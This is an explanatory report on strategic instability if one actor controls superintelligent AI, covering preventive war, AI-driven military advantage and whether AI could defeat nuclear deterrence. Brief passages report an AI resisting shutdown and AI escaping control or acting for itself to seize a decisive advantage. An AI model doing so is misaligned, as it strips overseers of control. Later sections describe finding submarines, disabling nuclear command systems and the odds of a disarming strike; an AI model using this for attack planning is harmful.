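# Strategic Instability When One Actor Controls Superintelligent AI

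## What the problem is and where it comes from

Strategic instability is a situation in which governments have reason to strike first. The term comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Researchers now also apply it to what might happen between states when one company or government has, or seems about to have, an AI system far more capable than anyone else's. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 what the government would do if a leading AI laboratory announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of human programmers.

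Mitre heads the work on global and emerging risks at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. The immediate worry behind his question is cyberwar. Programmers find the flaws that attackers use to enter a network, and a million programmers might find flaws much faster than defenders could repair them. But the Chinese and Russian governments would hear the announcement on the same day as the American government, and their reactions could be as dangerous as the model. Mitre urged officials to think through such contingencies in advance, including one in which China gets ahead.

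### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as a system that can do any job a skilled person does at a computer. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outdo the best physicist at physics and the best general at planning a campaign. The terms are used loosely, and Mitre counts both human-level and superhuman systems as AGI, so RAND's work on "AGI" also applies to superintelligence. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop in Ottawa, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AGI to be a brief stage before superintelligence, because its owner could immediately run many copies of it at higher than human speed.

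Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, complained that officials and commentators kept confusing pre-emptive attacks with preventive ones. A pre-emptive attack answers an assault that is under way or believed to be imminent, as when a state bombs missile launchers whose crews are preparing to fire. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state that wrecked a foreign data centre two years before the model inside it was finished would be acting preventively. Gray added "precautionary" war, which a state wages on the mere suspicion that a threat might one day emerge. An attack on an AI programme whose results nobody can foresee would be close to precautionary war.

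Strategic stability is a situation in which no state gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Among nuclear powers, it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines on patrol are the usual example. An attacker might destroy every silo and airfield and still not find the submarines, so it has little to gain by attacking. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, calls the survival of these submarines central to strategic stability.

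A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Having the best fighter aircraft is not enough. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that a state would have such an advantage if it could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

### The American nuclear monopoly

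From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest historical precedent for the situation Mitre described. As pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes, both sides knew the monopoly would not last, because the Soviet Union had its own programme and spies helping it.

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, examined the American war plans of those years and found that the planners thought mainly about winning a war with the bomb, and much less about deterring one. The first plan, Pincher, took shape in the spring of 1946 and called for a prompt air offensive against Soviet industry. This led easily to the idea of striking first, because no complete defence against bombers existed and the surest protection was to destroy them before they took off. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic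 tests at Bikini went further and asked for a new definition of aggression that would let American forces attack before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the President should consider it.

Preventive war never became official policy, but it had advocates in high places. The most public of them spoke up in 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended. In August of that year the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, spoke in Boston of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him. The strategist Bernard Brodie later called the idea's supporters "a very small but earnest minority". Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile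 is somewhat suspicious of this recollection because he thinks Truman read the later doctrine of deterrence back into years before planners had adopted it.

It would be easy to conclude that the United States held a decisive strategic advantage and chose not to use it. The military's own estimates suggest otherwise. The Harmon Report of 1949, a study for the Joint Chiefs, considered atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. Its authors expected them to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and to leave the population's will to fight largely intact, perhaps even stronger. Sole possession of a revolutionary weapon was a great advantage. It was probably not a decisive one, at least with the bombs and bombers of the day. (Washington also proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, which Moscow turned down.)

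The comparison with AI is also weak because superintelligence would probably be harder to detect than a nuclear test. British and American weather aircraft detected the Soviet test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, no comparable way of detecting superintelligence is likely to exist. Rivals might not know when one of them had developed it, and the developer itself might realise this only gradually.

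### Bostrom's concept and RAND's five problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the debate about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The first project to build a superintelligence might gain such an advantage and then form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single effective decision-maker at the top. In an earlier essay, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom had warned of the harms and risks if one nation tried to create a singleton by force while others still had significant power to resist.

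Bostrom took the American nuclear monopoly as a precedent and asked why the United States had not exploited it. One possible reason is that people are wary of risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. *Superintelligent takeover*, in Dialogue Review, retells his argument that many such inhibitions would not apply to an AI acting for itself. They may well apply to a president or chief executive who controls one. How an actor would use the advantage therefore depends largely on whether that actor is an AI or a human institution. The strategic studies of the past two years deal mostly with institutions.

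Participants in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about how large a lead a team would need to outcompete the rest of the world. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. A participant objected that this was too high, since the team would only have to overcome selected targets, such as the main armies, and could steal what it did not make. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that theft works only for someone better at it than everyone else. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

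Today's leading companies spend many times a billion dollars, so the multiple is smaller, but the question of speed remains. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a jump that would matter, in which the first project to automate AI research, given enough computing power, might make decades' worth of progress in a few months.

RAND's contribution was to set this concern among others that defence officials would recognise. Mitre's testimony, which drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd, listed five problems that AGI poses for national security:

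- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly yield a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by favouring those who search for hidden forces over those who hide them.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware.
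- Artificial entities: an AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as a player in its own right, and might resist people who tried to switch it off.
- Instability: the race for AGI might bring on a war that superiority was meant to deter.

The fifth problem feeds on the first, but it does not require the first to be real. Mitre stressed that what governments believe about AGI's feasibility, and about the advantage of getting there first, could matter as much as the technology. A state might attack to forestall a wonder weapon that would never have worked. (He wrote that miscalculation could bring on "preemptive" strategies; in Gray's terms most of what he feared is preventive.)

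His second problem has the opposite implication. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. If that holds for AI, a rival who comes second has less to fear, and less reason to attack, than Bostrom's concept implies. It is much harder to say whether it holds for a technology that might itself speed up adoption.

Mitre also warned that progress on one problem may worsen another, according to a talk summary in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, locking a powerful model inside a secret military site would keep it away from amateurs but make it look more threatening to other countries. RAND followed up in September 2025 with a collection of essays, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*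 (2025). One contributor, James Fearon, is known for the bargaining theory of war, which explains why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

### Why the single actor may be a company

The scientists of the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb for the American state during the war, working in isolation. Private firms, by contrast, build the strongest AI systems, keep models in-house that are stronger than those they have released, and decide when to release them. At the end of September 2026, Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* linked to a report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new model at the last minute over safety concerns. A government may therefore depend on a company to learn that a decisive capability exists. Pruet and colleagues, writing from the company side, concede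 that security experts need better information from AI laboratories, as theorists of deterrence once needed it from nuclear scientists.

"One actor" can mean three things. It may be a company acting alone, which owns the system and decides how to use it, subject only to ordinary law. It may be a company that keeps its owners and staff but takes direction from its government, which could, for example, order it to serve the armed forces and refuse foreign customers. Or it may be a state running the work itself, in a project it starts from nothing or creates by nationalising AI companies or forcing them to merge. A rival needs to know which of these it faces in order to know whose promise to ask for and whom to threaten. For example, a company that promises not to sell its system for use in war cannot guarantee that its government will never seize the system.

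In practice the cases overlap. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect powerful AI to make the public and private sectors harder to tell apart, since a company could use it to influence the government and a government could use it to take over more of the economy. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking other people's. Foreign intelligence services might not be able to tell which case they faced, or might not believe what they heard.

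All three cases assume that somebody controls the system, which is a large assumption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely if it arrives soon. They included controllable versions in their scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them. The authors see a risk of extremely fast, AI-driven war if several actors each control a superintelligence, and a risk of global tyranny if only one does. The dangerous time for relations between states may fall between these two scenarios, when one actor looks likely to gain a permanent lead and the others can still try to prevent it.

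### Where things stand in December 2026

Superintelligence in the strict sense does not yet exist. The strongest AI systems are better than nearly every human at some kinds of intellectual work, but none is far better at nearly all of them.

American official language now obscures this. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. The order's text, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, which is broad enough to cover a program that recommends films. So when the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declares that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and promises "security rewards"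 to whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem", it is referring to AI in general. A foreign official who knows only the strict sense of the term could read this as a bid for supremacy.

Governments are already responding to existing AI systems. Trump discussed the risks of AI over lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders hours before he signed the order, and Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that executives also signed a separate accord. Officials and researchers have also begun to rehearse for stronger systems. The day after Mitre's testimony, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted the Ottawa workshop, which brought security and intelligence officials together with AI researchers and company representatives. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that ran the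 same AGI crisis four times, each time asking a simulated committee of the National Security Council to recommend what the United States should do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a five per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan.

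## How a lead in AI could become military dominance

An AI model is a large file that runs on chips in a data centre. It cannot sink a ship or hold a port. Whoever owns the best model has to turn it into something that threatens other states, such as access to their networks, better weapons, or an economy that can outbuild theirs. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

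- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend
- political effects further downstream

A lead in AI can cause a country to lose power as well as gain it. A country whose AI escapes its control is worse off for having been first. Military capabilities should also be considered separately, because a cyberattack can follow a technical advance within days, while a new class of ship takes much longer to build. A developer can also use its AI to build better AI, which contributes to every other route to gaining or losing power.

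### Faster AI research

AI researchers think of changes to a model, write the code, run experiments on chips and study the results. If AI could do all of this, a developer could run thousands of artificial researchers around the clock. They would produce a better model, which would then do the research even faster. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates its research. He also points out that an advantage depends on the size of the capability gap, so crossing some threshold a week early would not be decisive.

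Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another when it automates its research, which then runs three times faster. The follower reaches the same point six months later. By then, the leader has made further progress that would have taken 18 months at the human pace. The follower is still only six months behind on the calendar, because it is where the leader was six months earlier.

What happens next depends on the assumptions. The table shows where both developers would be a year after the leader automated, counting progress from the point of automation.

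| After month 6 | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in progress | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work at three times the old pace | 36 months | 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| The leader's better AI raises its pace to ten times | 78 months | 18 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| The follower has fewer chips and manages only twice the old pace | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months | 8 months |
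| The leader runs out of easy gains and returns to the old pace | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| The follower steals the leader's model and has as many chips | 36 months | 36 months | none | none |

The military value of a six-month lead in AI depends on what the leader does with it. Suppose the leader's AI designs a submarine that takes five years to build. If the follower's AI produces the same design six months later, the follower launches its own submarine six months after the leader, which is too short a gap to win a war. But if the leader's AI writes a cyberweapon that can be used the same day, the leader could use it for six months before the follower is able to counter it.

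The threefold speed-up is at the low end of the estimates used in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND (2026). Those estimates, from Eth and Davidson, put the gain from automation at three to six times. Better software already doubles the effective power of a given stock of chips about every six months, and automation might shorten that to one or two months. The estimates for automation are projections, since no developer has yet automated the whole process.

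Sytsma assumes that only half of software progress matters for the technology's overall quality, and that only a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after rivals imitate what they can. Even so, a fourfold speed-up would make the quality gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, grow by roughly two thirds a year. This rate is very sensitive to the assumption about imitation and would double if half of the speed-up survived instead of a quarter.

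The supply of chips is the main limit on how quickly this feedback loop can run. Ideas for better models have to be tested, and the tests use the same chips that train models and serve customers. A developer with a million AI researchers but too few chips would have a long queue of untested ideas. This limit slows the follower more than the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, predicts that the loop will tighten as the company's models do more of the research, so that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which supports the stricter export controls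 it wants, but the reasoning seems sound.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the shortest route from a better model to power over other states, because they require almost no manufacturing. An actor with a model that can find flaws in software, and enough chips to run it at scale, can gain access to other people's networks for spying, theft or sabotage.

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic says the model can find software vulnerabilities on its own and combine several minor ones into one serious break-in. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared his country's position to sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. Later that year, companies' AI agents broke into real outside systems during tests.

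Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. By the same reasoning, the US government could use an American model to get deeper into Chinese infrastructure, and officials in Beijing presumably understand this.

Defenders can use the same tools, however. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. Repairs to widely used software like a browser protect everyone who installs the update, including the leader's rivals. But a government could also keep the best model to itself, quietly repair its own systems and leave foreign ones as they are. Until its rivals caught up, it would have the advantage in both attack and defense.

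Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of power that a lead in AI could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy, which makes it close to a decisive strategic advantage. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure falls at the lower level in their scheme, because the victim would lose its electricity but still have its missiles.

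Cyber operations may matter most for their effect on the AI race. Delaney suggests that a side with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its adversaries' AI development. In the example above, the follower would then stall instead of retracing the leader's path six months behind, and the lag would grow for as long as the interference worked.

### New weapons

A superintelligence would not be a single weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a way to fast-track all later military innovation. Their examples include new kinds of drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, sensors that reveal submarines, and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. (Whether anything of the kind could defeat nuclear deterrence is a large question of its own.)

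Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate, and the last of the twelve submarines in America's planned Columbia class would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Armed forces buy equipment assuming that science moves at its usual speed, so their whole procurement schedule would be wrong.

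It is unclear whether AI will speed up science that much. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who has set the goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI might even slow science down, because researchers may keep using an incorrect theory for longer if AI improves its predictions. Pruet and colleagues find the case for acceleration stronger with each new result, but they concede that very few measurements exist.

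Even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through laboratories, test ranges and factories. Simulation may replace some of the testing, but not all of it, especially for a weapon that has to work the first time against an enemy trying to defeat it. The armed forces then have to adopt the weapon. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the services assimilate it.

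Anthropic disagrees with Danzig about adoption and expects a government to field new abilities in targeting or drone swarm coordination within weeks. It notes that the Chinese armed forces are already buying commercial AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The two views are closer than they seem, because Anthropic's examples are mostly software for existing machines, and a drone can receive an update overnight. Danzig was talking about an institution's habits, which change more slowly.

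Some military advantages might need no new hardware. Pruet and colleagues consider how many decisions ahead a system can reliably plan. If one commander can see ten steps ahead and an opponent can see only six, the commander can offer the opponent a supply route that looks attractive but leads to disaster at the eighth step, and the opponent cannot detect the trap. Planning seven steps ahead instead of six would not help the opponent here, but planning eight would reveal the trap, so the benefits of extra compute could arrive in jumps.

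An essay in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is more doubtful about the advantage of superior decisions. It argues that AGI could make better decisions than people and would certainly make them faster, but that existing political and military realities would make both advantages less revolutionary than they appear. For example, an army that received its orders within a second would still need time to reach the front.

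### Economic and industrial growth

Economic growth is the slowest route to military dominance, but it may also be the most thorough. Historically, a state's wealth and population have limited its influence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country could expand its workforce by adding chips. Its larger economy could then pay for more chips, research and weapons than its rivals could afford.

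Sytsma built a mathematical model of two competing economies to find out when an early lead of this kind grows and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between the economies in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Most of these gaps would shrink on their own, because the follower imitates and invests. But the gaps also widen one another. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys hardware.

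When hardware is plentiful and AI research does not accelerate itself, the lead grows if the strength of the feedback from quality to use, multiplied by the strength of the feedback from use to quality, exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both feedbacks have a strength of 0.9 and both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows easily. In another, the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1 and the gaps fade at 0.25. The products are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the two economies return to parity.

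Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. With a six-month head start, the follower was on course to converge with the leader in about a fifth of them. In 45 to 53 per cent, depending on how quickly investment could respond, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly. Lengthening the head start to two years made the extreme outcomes more common but left the share that converged at about a fifth. The length of the head start therefore mainly affects how far the follower falls behind, while the feedbacks determine whether the lead lasts.

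These shares measure how many combinations of assumptions produce each result, not how likely the result is, and a different choice of ranges would change them. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The results are more useful for identifying what causes the gap. Self-accelerating AI research was present in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases, though even in those the gap took about ten years on average to open.

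The follower's chances of stopping the process also depend on whether AI research accelerates itself. Sytsma tested a package of strong measures, such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, that began once the leader was five times richer than the follower. The package prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-accelerating research, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it.

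How quickly a country can benefit from a lead in AI depends heavily on construction. Sytsma uses estimates of two and a half to six and a half years to bring a chip factory into operation, and one to five and a half years for a data centre. The country with the best model may not be the one that gains most from it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warns that the United States and China may not be AI's largest economic beneficiaries. Sytsma also states explicitly that an economic advantage of any size is not the same as the ability to coerce. A rich country may still choose not to fight, or may face a poor country that has nuclear weapons.

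### How large the American lead is

The United States leads China by months in AI models and has a much larger lead in hardware. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, puts the current gap at six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI.

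Recent estimates disagree about whether the lead in AI is shrinking or growing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

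Sixteen times the compute gives a lead of only half a year, partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. A large advantage in chips therefore puts a developer fewer steps ahead than one might expect. The other reason is that following is easier than leading. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without these benefits, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

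Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms trying to copy its models had collected more than 180 million messages from them in five months, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The company's new defences have since reduced this collection by 90 to 99 per cent, though it has said they may not work for long.

In the compounding example, a seven-month lag at three times the old pace amounts to 21 months of progress at the old pace. If the leader kept its best models in-house while it automated research, followers would have much less to copy, and the lag might grow towards ChinaTalk's higher figure. At 14 months, the same speed-up would give a gap of 42 months. Secrecy would then widen the gap about as much as doubling the speed of the leader's research.

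Data centres show how far apart the two countries are in hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a report on Epoch AI's analysis by the Spanish technology site Xataka. Nvidia's latest chips are about two and a half times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data centre would deliver only about 40 per cent as much computing as one using Nvidia's chips with the same power supply.

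China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. People often cite this as its decisive advantage, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power helps to run inefficient chips but can't make up for missing ones. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured in processing power, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

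Besides Huawei's chips, China uses legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported in October on estimates that count all of these, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They put China's computing power at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s now and 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of that computing power coming from chips designed in the United States. Much of the American lead therefore depends on American policy. CFR estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls and less copying.

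China may benefit if AI research accelerates later rather than sooner. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that the United States will prevail if research accelerates soon, but acknowledges that China will be in a strong position if this happens only in the 2030s.

### Would the lead be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could be decisive in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Pruet and colleagues group it with other work on how rapid progress could turn even a small head start into a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the power a sole owner of superintelligence might have over other states to the Spanish conquerors' power over the Aztecs. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because smallpox and many thousands of indigenous allies contributed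 greatly to the fall of the Aztec empire, and steel and horses alone would probably not have been enough.

CNAS argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than other means, and sometimes the conversion might not work at all. Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a "normal technology" supports a similar conclusion, since they expect gradual gains that would give rivals time to adapt.

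Much of the dispute is about whether capability arrives smoothly or in jumps. Pruet and colleagues also describe a case in between, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. This case fits the evidence of 2026 best. It also complicates both sides' arguments, because extraordinary ability in cybersecurity, the one field that needs no factories, could matter long before AI is superhuman at everything else.

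The other half of the dispute is about how long the lead would last. Six or seven months is long enough for a devastating cyber campaign but far too short to build a new fleet or a dominant economy. To achieve dominance by the slower routes, the leader would have to extend its lead by cutting off rivals' chip supplies, keeping its methods secret or sabotaging their research. All of these are possible, though rivals would probably notice some of them. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country that comes second can still recover.

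## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet they cannot make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours to show why even an enormous AI-driven boom might not let a country dictate to a nuclear rival. James Fearon explains why in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which size and strength tended to decide. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state fighting for its survival can outbid a strong one.

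Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power only if it removed that power's ability to retaliate. The owner would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and destroy them and the fixed missile silos almost simultaneously. It would also have to keep the rival's leaders from ordering a launch during the attack, and intercept any surviving missiles that were launched. Strategists call a completely successful attack of this kind a "splendid first strike".

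### Finding the submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound carries far through it, so navies have to listen for very quiet vessels in a noisy ocean.

AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Winter-Levy mentions sonar, instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellite radar that may pick up a submarine's faint wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites that fire laser pulses, which might reveal a submarine 200 metres down in clear weather. It also suggests using underwater drones to follow each submarine after a satellite has found it. AI might also improve the sensors. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors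 that work at higher temperatures would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, and that researchers are already using AI to look for them.

The defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam or sabotage the sensors, and keep its real submarines in home waters it can guard. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

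The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Govind Pimpale writes in his longer study that the Navy could track almost all of the submarines that carried ballistic missiles. Winter-Levy replies that this advantage never made a disarming strike possible, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

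Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts and so shrink the area that an attacker would have to bombard. Even without advanced AI, the defender can move the trucks at night or under cloud, hide them in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. Moving the trucks at random also helps, because even a superintelligence could not predict their routes, but it would not protect them from a satellite network that tracked them continuously.

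Pimpale thinks an attacker would avoid most of this problem by striking in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese launchers sit in known garrisons and most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a response. A country that regularly disperses its launchers and keeps more submarines on patrol is much less vulnerable to such a strike, but doing so costs more and leads to more accidents.

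### Disabling command systems and intercepting survivors

An attacker might prevent nuclear retaliation by stopping launch orders from reaching missile crews. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most likely way for AI to disrupt such a system. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might break the encryption that protects military messages, which would let an attacker forge them.

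Governments can respond by isolating these networks from the internet more strictly, running several systems on different software, and distributing random codes on paper. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Handing launch decisions to machines or junior officers also creates dangers, however. Fearon also points out that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact.

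Missile defence would have to destroy the rest. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. He imagines AI making interceptors so cheap that a country could deploy thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The country under attack could add decoys, manoeuvring missiles and weapons that missile defences cannot stop, such as Poseidon, the very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. A desperate government could even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

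### The arithmetic

Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. On average, two launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.97 per cent per launcher, or roughly one miss in 3,900 attempts.

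The table shows how other assumptions change the result. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real arsenal.

| Attacker's abilities | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of destroying each launcher | 2 | 13% |
| 99.974% chance of destroying each launcher | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99% per launcher, and missile defence stops nine in ten of the rest | 0.2 | 82% |
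| 99% per launcher, and an 80% chance that a cyberattack silences all survivors | 0.4 | 83% |
| 99% chance that tracking works for every launcher, 1% chance that it fails for all | 2 | 99% |

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. A successful attack on the command system sharply raises the attacker's chances because it would stop every surviving launcher from firing. But shared failures can also ruin an attack. A type of decoy that fools the attacker's AI in one place may fool it everywhere, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that today's frontier systems are vulnerable to such manipulation. In the last row of the table, the attacker escapes retaliation 99 times in 100, and in the remaining case all 200 missiles get through. Nobody could know beforehand whether the chance of that disaster was 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

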